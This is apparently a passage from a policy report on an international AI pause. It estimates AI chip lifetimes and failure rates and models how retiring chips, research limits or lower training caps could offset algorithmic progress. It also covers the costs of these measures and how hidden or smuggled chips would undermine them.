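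Companies replace some working chips because newer ones do more computing for the same electricity, and many data centres have only a fixed supply of power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. A company with a data centre full of A100s could therefore about triple its computing capacity by replacing them with B200s, without using more electricity.

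Many old chips move to less demanding jobs before they leave service. In March 2025 Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for training frontier models, which it defined as models among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It counted the time from a design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It left out designs used within the previous seven months, because developers might still train another frontier model on them.

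For the five designs released from 2017 onward that met these conditions, beginning with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Older designs had a median of 2.6 years. These figures slightly overstate the time because developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. A few models remained unresolved because their developers hadn't said which chips they used.

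The 3.9-year figure applies to a chip design, not to an individual chip. Nvidia started shipping the H100 in 2022 and was still selling some in late 2025. An H100 bought then would already have been a three-year-old design, and might have spent less than a year in frontier training.

Chips that leave frontier training can stay in service. Among the notable models Epoch AI tracks, the longest gap between a chip's release and the last model trained on it was 6.5 years, and chips can serve customers after nobody trains on them. Epoch AI also found that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to fall below half of total computing power about four years after its introduction. The generation's share falls because companies buy so many newer chips, so it would fall even if no old chip ever broke. In a pause with no production, a chip that had moved from training to serving customers would remain part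 of the installed stock, and its owner could move it back to training.

### How often chips fail

The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation over about six years. It uses survival analysis, which can estimate lifetimes even when some GPUs are still working at the end of the study. Reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat from each GPU.

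Titan also needed three large rounds of repairs, two on the mechanical assembly around the GPUs and one on the circuit boards. Failures can therefore come in waves when a whole batch has the same fault, and a steady yearly rate is accurate only on average. Titan's GPUs were released in 2012 for scientific computing, so their failure rates don't apply directly to modern AI chips, which use far more power.

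Delta, a system at the University of Illinois, is a closer match. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,056 of its A100 and H100 GPUs over two and a half years, for 11.7 million GPU-hours, or about 1,300 GPU-years (own calculation). H100s had memory errors about 3.2 times as often per GPU as A100s, but their other critical hardware was more reliable. The researchers estimated that a larger system would need about 5 percent more GPUs than a job uses, so that the job could keep running through failures.

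Most such errors don't destroy a chip. Some disappear when an operator restarts the machine. Others come from a cable, a power supply or a cooling part that a technician can replace. Modern Nvidia chips can also stop using a damaged section of their memory and switch to a spare. The damage is usually permanent only when the chip or its memory fails in a way these fixes can't repair, because the manufacturer joins the two in one package that a data centre can't take apart.

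*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) has data from a much larger group of chips over a much shorter time. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in GPU memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its chips a year (own calculation).

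Meta counted interruptions, not discarded chips, so nine percent is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. The period was also too short to show how chips wear out in their fourth or fifth year. New machines often have more faults in their first months, when defective parts show up, so the rate may fall at first as a cluster ages.

None of the three sources gives the share of chips permanently lost each year. The calculations below use 2 to 4 percent, based on a judgement that between a quarter and just under half of the faults Meta recorded ended in a scrapped chip.

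The most pessimistic claim about chip lifetimes comes from an unnamed architect at Google's parent company. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2024 that the architect expected data-centre GPUs to last one to two years under heavy use, and three at most. The claim came without data, and it is hard to reconcile with the Titan supercomputer, which ran for about six years, though its operators replaced many parts. Epoch AI thinks that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Its methodology assumes a typical life of three to six years, though it notes that the true figure is controversial.

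### What attrition would do to effective compute

Suppose chip production stops on the first day of a pause, governments retire no chips, and algorithms improve threefold a year. Numbers in this part without a named source are the report's own calculations.

In the simplest case, 2 to 4 percent of the remaining chips fail permanently each year. After five years, 12.2 to 13.6 million of the original 15 million H100e would still be in service. At g = 3, algorithms would have improved 243-fold by then, so effective compute would be about 200 to 220 times what it was at the start. At that rate, a year of chip failures offsets one to two weeks of algorithmic progress.

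The pattern is very different if every chip works perfectly until its fifth birthday and then leaves service. After one year of the pause, the chips that were more than four years old at the start would be gone. If sales had been growing 3.3-fold a year, those chips made up 1/3.3⁴ of the initial stock, or 0.8 percent. After two years, the chips that were more than three years old at the start would be gone, or 2.8 percent of the initial stock.

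| Years since the pause began | Effective compute, 2% yearly loss | Effective compute, 4% yearly loss | Stock gone, fixed five-year life | Effective compute, fixed five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9× | 2.9× | 0.8% | 3.0× |
| 2 | 8.6× | 8.3× | 2.8% | 8.7× |
| 3 | 25× | 24× | 9% | 25× |
| 4 | 75× | 69× | 30% | 56× |
| 5 | 220× | 198× | 100% | 0 |

The fixed lifetime makes almost no difference for the first three years. About a fifth of the original stock stops working in the fourth year, and the remaining 70 percent stops in the fifth. Effective compute peaks at about 64 times its starting level after nearly four and a half years, and returns to the starting level only about a day before the last chip stops.

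The stock would shrink slowly at first because purchases grew so fast in the past. With growth of 3.3-fold a year, companies bought only about one four-hundredth as much capacity five years ago as they do now, so few chips are reaching the age of five today. The stock would begin to shrink quickly only when the large purchases made just before the pause reached that age. If companies had bought the same amount every year, they would lose a fifth of their chips in the first year under the same rule.

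Real sales fit this pattern fairly well. In the January table, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 made up almost 9 percent of capacity, and those sold from 2022 through 2024 made up 38 percent. If the pause had started at the end of 2025, those shares of the counted stock would have gone after three and four years respectively, compared with 9 and 30 percent in the table above. Slower growth before the pause would make the stock somewhat older. At 2.5-fold a year, 2.6 percent would be gone after one year and 40 percent after four, and effective compute would still peak at more than 50 times its starting level.

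Chips don't all fail at the same age, so a sudden end to the stock is unrealistic. If lifetimes were spread evenly between three and six years, the range Epoch AI considers likely, the stock would shrink more gradually. About 2.5 percent would be gone after one year, 27 percent after three and 86 percent after five. Effective compute would still reach about 37 times its starting level after four and a half years.

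Even if chips lasted only three years, the architect's upper limit, effective compute wouldn't stay flat. About 9 percent of the stock would leave service in the first year and 30 percent by the end of the second. Effective compute would peak at about seven times its starting level, then fall to zero within months. A lifetime that short would end the overhang in the third year, but it would also leave no AI chips for any other use.

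Faster algorithmic progress makes attrition matter even less. At g = 6, the constant loss of 2 to 4 percent leaves effective compute 6,300 to 7,000 times higher after five years. In the fixed-life case, effective compute peaks at about 1,400 times its starting level.

The slower research described in the previous section lowers these numbers, but not by much if the stock barely shrinks. With the power of 0.4, the constant-loss case gives an increase of about 160 to 200 times after five years at g = 3, and the fixed-life case peaks at about 54 times. If ideas also get harder to find, the constant-loss case gives only about 14 to 16 times after five years.

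### Why a pause would make chips last longer

Estimates of how long owners keep their chips come from a period when they could buy better ones. A production halt would remove the main reason to replace a working chip. Owners could no longer replace old chips with newer ones that did three times as much work for the same power, so scrapping the old ones would only leave data centre space unused.

Keeping an old chip running is also cheap. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with the other equipment in the data centre. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 14 cents an hour, or $1,200 a year (own calculation), while Epoch AI puts the chip's average price at $25,000 or more. An owner who has already bought the chip gains from running it as long as customers pay more than the electricity and upkeep cost.

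Old chips would probably be more profitable to run during a pause than they are now. According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30 percent in 2026 because supply was tight, even though factories were producing more chips than ever. With no new supply, and with better algorithms allowing each chip to do more useful work, an old chip could become more valuable each year. A strict pause might lower that value by banning some uses and so reducing demand, but most proposals would still allow companies to serve existing models.

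Owners could also work harder to prevent losses. A company that now sends a faulty server back to the manufacturer could instead build a working one from the good parts of several broken servers. It could also run chips more slowly or cool them better, which Titan's record suggests would help them last. Running chips more slowly would reduce the work done each day, but not the capacity available for a large training run later.

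The halt could also speed up the loss of chips, because factories that stopped making them might stop making replacement packages and boards too. A failure that a technician can fix today with a new part could then become permanent. Failures could also become more common as the chips aged. Even if the loss rose to 9 percent a year, the highest rate that Meta's interruptions would imply, effective compute would still be about 150 times its starting level after five years at g = 3.

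Using chips for longer has a much larger effect than these extra failures. In the fixed-life case, keeping every chip for six years instead of five gives algorithms another year to improve before the stock collapses, which triples peak effective compute to more than 190 times its starting level.

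## What a deliberate retirement programme could achieve and cost

Ordinary failures take only a few percent of AI chips out of service each year, so governments that wanted to hold effective compute flat would have to retire most of the stock themselves. They could make one large cut at the start of a pause or retire chips steadily throughout it.

### One large cut or steady cuts

A single cut lowers effective compute at once, and better algorithms then push it back up. If a share s of the stock stays in service, effective compute returns to its starting level after

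ln(1/s) / ln g years

The table applies this to the 15 million H100e of the worked examples (own calculations).

| Share retired at once | Left in service (H100e) | Years bought at g = 3 | Years bought at g = 6 | Years bought at g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 million | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 67% | 5 million | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1.5 million | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 150,000 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

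A 90 percent cut would leave the world with less computing capacity than OpenAI alone was using in December 2025, and would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at g = 3. After that, effective compute would grow past its starting level. To offset another 2.1 years of progress, governments would have to retire 90 percent of the remaining chips.

Retiring 67 percent of the remaining chips each year would leave a tenth of the stock after 2.1 years, by which time algorithmic progress would have offset a single 90 percent cut made at the start. The single cut keeps effective compute far lower until then, but customers lose most of their service on the first day. Steady retirement also lets governments change the rate as they learn how fast algorithms are improving.

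Early cuts look better under the corrected curve, in which research slows as the chip stock shrinks. With the power of 0.4, algorithmic progress takes 5.3 years to offset a 90 percent cut at g = 3, instead of 2.1, and 3.2 years at g = 6, instead of 1.3. Steady cuts that hold effective compute flat would bring the stock down to a tenth after 3.4 years at g = 3, so making the whole cut on the first day would keep effective compute at or below its starting level for almost two years longer (own calculations).

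For a 99 percent cut, the same formula gives 26 years at g = 3 and 16 years at g = 6. These figures are much less reliable because they extrapolate the exponent of 0.4 to a hundredfold cut. Companies could also shorten the time by moving all their remaining chips into research, though that would leave none to serve customers. If research used a fifth of the stock before the cut and all of it afterwards, the formula would give 14 years for a 99 percent cut at g = 3 and only 2.8 years for a 90 percent cut (own calculations).

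Governments have to find chips before they can retire them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives states 120 days to locate their clusters and bring them into declared facilities. In that time, algorithmic progress would raise effective compute by about 43 percent at g = 3 and 80 percent at g = 6. To return to the starting level, governments would then have to cut physical computing capacity immediately by 30 or 45 percent, respectively (own calculations).

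### What the chips are worth

MIRI put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a price of around $30,000. At $31,250 each, buying the 10 million H100e that governments would retire in the first year at g = 3 would cost about $310 billion (own calculation).

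That is probably too high per unit of capacity, because newer chips do more computing for the money. If a chip rated at 2.5 H100e sold for $40,000, an assumed price, each H100e would cost $16,000. But the stock may reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, which would raise the total cost by more than the lower price would reduce it (own calculations).

| Starting stock | g | Retired in the first year | Value at $31,250 per H100e | Value at $16,000 per H100e |
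|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 3 | 10 million | $310 billion | $160 billion |
| 15 million | 6 | 12.5 million | $390 billion | $200 billion |
| 52 million | 3 | 35 million | $1.1 trillion | $550 billion |
| 52 million | 6 | 43 million | $1.4 trillion | $690 billion |

The cost falls quickly after the first year. Starting from 15 million H100e, worth about $470 billion at the higher price, governments would retire two-thirds of the stock in the first year at g = 3. They would then retire chips worth about $100 billion in the second year and $35 billion in the third.

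Measured by purchase price, retiring the last chips therefore gains the most delay per dollar. Going from a 90 percent cut to a 99 percent cut would add $42 billion to a cost of about $420 billion and double the delay under the basic rule (own calculations). But those last chips would be worth more to their owners, because chips would be far scarcer and customers would pay more to use them.

Purchase prices also leave out the income that owners would lose. Assuming a rent of $2 an hour and 70 percent use, an H100e would earn about $11,000 a year after electricity. Retiring 10 million H100e would therefore cost owners about $110 billion a year, or $550 billion over five years, even if rents didn't rise (own calculation). Their buildings and power connections would also lose much of their value. Taxpayers' share of these losses would depend on the compensation scheme, though the US constitution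 requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

Governments have agreed to scrap expensive equipment before. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. Those governments owned the ships and warheads they gave up, whereas most AI chips belong to companies that have spent billions of dollars on them and expect a return.

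### What users would lose

Retiring two-thirds of the chips could reduce service by less than two-thirds, because developers keep finding ways to run a model of a given quality on fewer chips. *The Price of Progress* attributed about a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models to better algorithms. If that continued, and companies kept using the same share of their chips to serve customers, service would stay level under a programme designed for g = 3 and halve every year under one designed for g = 6 (own calculations).

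| Programme | Service on the first day | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% a year, running costs fall threefold | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 83% a year, running costs fall threefold | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 67% a year, running costs don't fall | 100% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Single 90% cut, running costs fall threefold | 10% | 30% | 90% | 270% |

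Even in the first row, users would lose the growth they would otherwise have had. If the chip stock had kept growing 2.6-fold a year while running costs fell threefold, companies could have provided almost eight times as much service after one year. A business that planned to put AI agents into all its departments might only be able to keep the ones it had, probably at a higher price.

Companies could use some of their research chips to serve customers instead, as the strictest of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require. A company that had split its chips evenly between research and service could then retire half of them without reducing its current service. The effect would be smaller worldwide, because many chips already run services or do other work. If frontier research uses a fifth of the world's stock, switching all of those chips to serving customers would make up for retiring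 20 percent of the stock (own calculation).

Users may not get the full threefold saving each year. Some methods that save training compute, such as the reasoning in Qwen3, make a model use more compute when it runs. Limits on research could also stop the savings, since MIRI's proposed ban covers improvements to inference as well as training.

A government that banned that research would lose the gains that protect users, but it would need to retire fewer chips. If g and the factor by which running costs fall each year both dropped to 1.2, a programme could retire 17 percent of chips a year with no loss of service. If the ban stopped savings on running costs but g stayed at 3, users would bear the whole loss from retiring chips.

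### What existing proposals would do with the chips

The main proposals disagree about whether to limit chips, algorithms or both. None of those described here sets a yearly retirement rate.

MIRI's proposed agreement, published in November 2025, would keep the chips in service under inspection, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research. Inspectors would rely partly on the fact that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check, but those chips would remain part of the installed stock because they could be switched on again.

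MIRI chose inspecting chips over removing them, though it accepts that removal would give more warning of a violation. Its draft agreement would force retirement only on a country that wanted to leave. That country would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. So governments would need to know how to retire a national stock within a year, even under an agreement that normally leaves chips running.

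MIRI's proposal would also let the United States and China jointly limit chip production, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The If Anyone Builds It site suggests stopping production of AI chips and monitoring those that exist. According to the site, stopping production would be simple because so few companies can make the chips and the machines used to make them, and a rival would need more than a decade to copy that supply chain. A production halt would depend on the research limits the site also proposes, since it would leave the existing stock almost intact for years.

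The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, which would let compute grow and slow algorithmic progress instead. In its scenario, which is not a forecast, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency. AI projects would have to publish their methods, so companies would gain less from racing to find new ones.

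Publishing everything could also speed up algorithmic progress. Companies built much of modern AI on methods others published, including the Transformer. Plan A's supporters reply that algorithms would spread anyway. If they are wrong about how much transparency slows research, the plan would combine a growing chip stock with fast algorithmic progress, the worst combination for overhang.

Some campaigners would instead get rid of both the AI chips and the factories that make them. They point out that the key parts of the chip supply chain are in the United States and allied countries, including Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. They think consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have improved slowly in recent years. But the same factories make chips for those devices, so governments would have to separate the two kinds of production or accept a much wider loss.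 One commenter on Plan A was willing to accept that loss, and suggested shutting down the most advanced chipmaking machines until computing returned to roughly its 2005 level.

Closing the chip factories alone would leave the overhang from better algorithms. But it would make a large cut in the number of chips last longer, because a government that broke the agreement couldn't quickly buy replacements.

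When another commenter proposed destroying many of the chips along with the factories, Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it could make a covert project more dangerous. He imagined a project with 100,000 GPUs, which would give its owner little advantage in a world full of data centres but might matter a great deal after a shutdown. In his example, negotiations to restart AI are still dragging on in 2040, and the project has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence could follow a few years after that. Kokotajlo didn't think it was obvious which plan was better.

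If the GPUs were H100s, the project would begin with less than 1 percent of a 15 million H100e stock, but after a 99 percent cut it would have two-thirds as much capacity as all the remaining legal chips. Improving algorithms by a factor of ten to a hundred in ten years implies a g of about 1.3 to 1.6, so Kokotajlo was already assuming that a small project would progress slowly. The corrected formula gives even less for a project that size, between 4-fold and 11-fold over the decade (own calculations). Reaching his upper figure of 100-fold would require help from AI systems or ideas developed elsewhere. Retirement still makes any undeclared chips more important, which is a reason to look for them before making the deepest cuts.

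Another participant in that discussion proposed restricting compute heavily while allowing research to continue, and claimed, without giving a calculation, that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The corrected formula gives 16 to 26 years for an immediate 99 percent cut, so the claim is plausible if "heavily" means a cut of that size and companies don't shift their chips into research. A 90 percent cut would gain only three to five years.

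### Reducing g with limits on research

A government that can slow algorithmic progress needs to retire fewer chips. The table starts from 15 million H100e and assumes that each rate of algorithmic progress, g, stays constant for ten years (own calculations).

| g with research limits | Slowdown needed from g = 3 | Slowdown needed from g = 6 | Yearly retirement | First-year value at $31,250 | H100e left after ten years |
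|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 39% | 67% | $310 billion | 250 |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 50% | $230 billion | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 63% | 77% | 33% | $160 billion | 260,000 |
| 1.2 | 83% | 90% | 17% | $80 billion | 2.4 million |

The largest benefit comes in later years. At g = 1.2, the world would still have 2.4 million H100e after a decade, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. At the same g, if 3 percent of chips failed each year in ordinary use, governments would have to retire only 14 percent of the rest each year.

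Getting from 3 to 1.2 would require slowing algorithmic research about sixfold, and getting there from 6 would require slowing it about tenfold. Nobody has tested whether a ban could do that. MIRI thinks a ban is feasible partly because few people do the work. It estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. But it also estimates that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge.

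Governments could pay researchers to work on something else. MIRI and If Anyone Builds It both cite the 1990s programmes that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Paying 5,000 researchers an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the value of the chips retired in the first year at g = 3 (own calculation). Judged only on price, limiting research is a better first step than retiring chips, but it is harder to verify.

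MIRI's draft includes rules meant to expose illegal research when developers use its results. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list and would have to show inspectors their code and data before starting. Researchers could still develop an unapproved method in small experiments, but would risk exposure if they used it in a larger legal run.

A rule about how companies divide their compute could also lower g without scrapping any chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies reserve at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. This leaves 5 percent for making models more capable, and the group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities by as much again. If companies had previously spent half their compute on research, their effective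 compute for advancing capabilities would fall to a fifth of its earlier level. With the power of 0.4, g would drop from 3 to about 1.8, or from 6 to about 2.6. The required retirement rate would fall to 44 percent a year if g were 1.8 and 61 percent if it were 2.6 (own calculations).

The same rule would reduce the loss to customers, because their share of the chips would rise from 50 to 70 percent. A company could retire 29 percent of its chips and still offer its old level of service (own calculation). The AI Futures Project also suggests that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would limit how much AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress. Auditors with deep access to the companies would have to enforce both rules.

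If such limits fail, a programme that relied on them would retire too few chips. If governments plan for a g of 1.5 and it stays at 3, effective compute doubles every year. If they plan for 1.2, it grows 2.5-fold a year (own calculations). Governments could reduce this risk by starting with the retirement rate for an unrestricted g and lowering it when tests of legal models show that algorithmic progress has slowed. That would cost more at first, but retiring too few chips early would add to the overhang and force governments to retire more later.

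### Lowering the legal training cap instead

Governments could leave all the chips in service and lower the cap on training runs by a factor of g each year. The strongest legal model would then stay about equally capable, because the compute allowed would shrink in proportion to the improvement in methods. This would cost owners and users much less than retiring chips.

The schedule works only while inspectors can enforce it. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half their peak speed. If the cap started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold a year, the time such a cluster needs to exceed it would also fall threefold a year (own calculations).

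| Years since the pause began | Legal cap at g = 3 (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of 16 H100s to one that a well-funded university lab might own. By the fifth year, inspectors would therefore have to watch every such lab, or lower the limit on unmonitored clusters as well. At g = 6, they would have to do so in about three years. Retiring two-thirds of the chips wouldn't prevent this, because many small clusters would remain.

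Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If the cap were to fall every year, the two governments would have to agree again each year, unless they wrote the schedule into the agreement at the start and required joint approval only to depart from it.

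If governments lowered the cap without retiring chips, the overhang would still grow. If they then abandoned the cap after five years at g = 3, companies could immediately use 243 times the original effective compute, compared with only the original amount if governments had also retired chips at the full rate.

The two measures also leave different amounts of time to stop a violator. A data centre the size of New Carlisle, with 470,000 H100e, could reach MIRI's cap in about 36 minutes if all its chips worked on one job at half their peak speed, so inspectors would be unlikely to stop it in time. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would take about 25 days, which might be long enough for other governments to intervene. After a 99 percent cut, all the world's remaining chips working together would need 78 days for a 10²⁷ FLOP run (own calculations).

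MIRI says destroying chips would give more warning "absent algorithmic advancements". If g is 3, a violator could get the result of that 10²⁷ FLOP run a year later with a third of the operations. The same data centre would then need about 8 days instead of 25, and about 3 days after two years. If governments removed two-thirds of its chips each year, it would still need 25 days.

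## Hidden chips, breakthroughs and other ways the offset fails

The retirement schedules depend on governments knowing how many chips remain and how fast algorithms are improving. An overseer, such as the technical body of an international agreement, would have to measure both every few months and adjust the schedule.

### Measuring chips and algorithms

The overseer would keep a ledger of chip capacity. It would start with the installed stock in H100e on the first day of the pause, add chips that left a factory, and subtract chips that inspectors had seen destroyed. Each entry would need a serial number and a location. An inspector should examine broken chips before they come off the ledger, because an owner could report working chips as broken and sell them.

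The opening count of chips is hard to get right. Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to show that 2 percent of the chips are missing. Factory records could, because few companies make AI chips. *Verifying the location of AI compute*, a part of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discusses tracking chips through the supply chain as an alternative to searching for secret data centres. The difference between the number of chips factories shipped and the number inspectors found would be the first estimate of the hidden stock, the chips no regulator has located.

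The overseer could measure algorithmic progress against a fixed capability, such as the test scores of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the pause began. Every quarter, testers would train several smaller models with the best methods available and find the smallest run that matched those scores. If that run took 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP a year later, algorithms would have improved threefold. The test would take little compute, since 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 12 days (own calculation).

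Testers would have to rule out distillation, write new questions of equal difficulty each time, and record how much compute a model uses to answer them. They would also need runs of several sizes, because a method could be much more valuable in a very large run than the smallest run suggested.

Multiplying the two results gives effective compute, which governments want to hold flat. Suppose that after one quarter 11.9 million of the original 15 million H100e remain, and the smallest matching run has fallen to 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The stock is then 79 percent of its original size and algorithms are 1.41 times as efficient, so effective compute is about 12 percent too high. Governments would have to retire another 1.2 million H100e to correct this (own calculations).

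A single quarterly test gives only a rough value for g. If the testers' estimate of the smallest run is off by up to 10 percent, a true g of 3 could be measured as anywhere from 2.0 to 4.4. After a full year, the same error would give a range of 2.7 to 3.3 (own calculations). The test also misses methods that companies keep secret. Requiring companies to publish their research would help with this, but it would also help anyone with hidden chips.

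### The quarterly schedule

To offset algorithmic progress, governments would have to retire 24 percent of the remaining stock each quarter at g = 3, and 36 percent at g = 6. These rates are for the first year, starting from 15 million H100e, and don't account for slower research (own calculations).

| Quarter | Retired at g = 3 (H100e) | Left at g = 3 | Retired at g = 6 (H100e) | Left at g = 6 |
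|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 million | 11.4 million | 5.4 million | 9.6 million |
| 2 | 2.7 million | 8.7 million | 3.5 million | 6.1 million |
| 3 | 2.1 million | 6.6 million | 2.2 million | 3.9 million |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 5.0 million | 1.4 million | 2.5 million |

The first quarter is the hardest. At g = 3, inspectors would have to watch owners destroy about 40,000 H100e every day, and by the end of the quarter owners would have destroyed the equivalent of almost eight data centres the size of New Carlisle (own calculations).

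If governments make each cut one quarter late, effective compute on each due date will be 1.3 times the scheduled level at g = 3, and 1.6 times at g = 6, until they catch up. If they missed the first cut entirely, they would have to retire 42 percent of the stock in the second quarter at g = 3, or 59 percent at g = 6 (own calculations). At g = 3, that would mean removing 6.3 million H100e in three months, after failing to remove 3.6 million in the previous three.

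Late cuts are the easiest failure to notice, because they appear in the ledger on the day the chips were due to be retired. Governments can allow for some delay by retiring each quarter's chips at the start of the quarter instead of the end. Effective compute then starts each quarter below the original level and rises back to it as algorithms improve.

### Hidden chips

Inspectors can't retire chips they haven't found. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, reports the project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of the chips are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators could trace most of the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia.

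The other 1.5 percent would be 225,000 H100e out of 15 million. These hidden chips would add little effective compute at first, but better algorithms would make them more useful too. After 3.8 years at g = 3, or 2.3 years at g = 6, they alone would provide as much effective compute as the whole world had when the pause began. From then on, effective compute would exceed its starting level even if governments destroyed every chip they knew about. If governments instead kept retiring known chips on schedule at g = 3, total effective compute would be 1.4 times its starting level after three years and 4.6 times after five (own calculations).

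The time available depends mostly on g and only weakly on the number of missing chips. The columns for slower research use the earlier correction, which makes research speed proportional to the chip stock raised to the power 0.4 (own calculations).

| Hidden share of the original stock | Years until it equals the original effective stock, g = 3 | Same, g = 6 | With slower research, g = 3 | With slower research, g = 6 |
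|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 17 | 10 |
| 1.5% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 10 | 6 |
| 3% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 7 | 4 |
| 8% | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4 | 2.4 |

Under the basic rule, finding two-thirds of the missing chips would cut the hidden share from 1.5 to 0.5 percent and gain exactly one year at g = 3. If research slows, the same search would gain about seven years.

Smuggling into China provides some evidence on whether Plan A's figure of 1.5 percent for hidden chips is realistic. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers moved there anyway. It combines an estimate from indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal channels with another from reports about sellers inside China. The combined median is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000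 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world stock and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 8 percent (own calculation), so Plan A's figure is near the bottom of the range.

If China joined an agreement, its government could find and declare many of the smuggled chips, so they wouldn't necessarily stay hidden. But the estimate gives an idea of how many chips can go missing when sellers have to check their customers. The public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, and most remain unproven in court. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators had detected a quarter of the diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. Inspectors estimating a hidden stock would also have to use the cases they had found to guess how many chips they had missed.

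A retirement programme would also make hiding chips more profitable. When the United States restricted another Nvidia chip in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months, according to a newspaper report that Epoch AI cites. Resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. Scrapping two-thirds of the world's chips in a year would probably push black-market prices much higher, so the share of chips that are hidden might grow after the programme began.

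Secret owners would still struggle to do one large training run with a few hundred chips in each of many offices, and some Chinese sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. But two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the capacity in Epoch AI's table of diverted chips (own calculation), so a single well-organised buyer could have gathered a large share of the total.

Such a buyer would need roughly 300 megawatts to run 225,000 H100e, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment (own calculation). 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI looks for data centres with satellite images and public records, and quotes its warning that it could miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Three or four sites just under that size could hold all the chips. Governments have sources that outside researchers lack,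 and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would combine sales records with electricity data, surprise inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. MIRI rejects voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Hidden chips also become more dangerous only if their owners can get the new algorithms. At g = 3, a secret project with 225,000 H100e would need 3.8 years to improve its algorithms enough to match the original effective stock, if it could freely use every new method from researchers elsewhere and their work didn't slow down. If it had to do its own research and used all its chips for that, the correction for scarce chips implies that it would need about 20 years, or about 11 if frontier research had used only a fifth of the world's chips before the pause (own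 calculations).

This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's view, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a secret project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But a programme that retired chips while researchers kept publishing better algorithms would lose the protection that Plan A gets from relying mainly on hardware. Owners of hidden chips would benefit from everyone else's research, and retiring more legal chips would reduce that benefit only if it slowed the research.

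An overseer might learn about hidden chips from unmatched serial numbers, unexplained electricity use or an informant. The reference test would not detect the chips because it measures algorithms, and a ledger that never included them would still balance.

### Phones and personal computers

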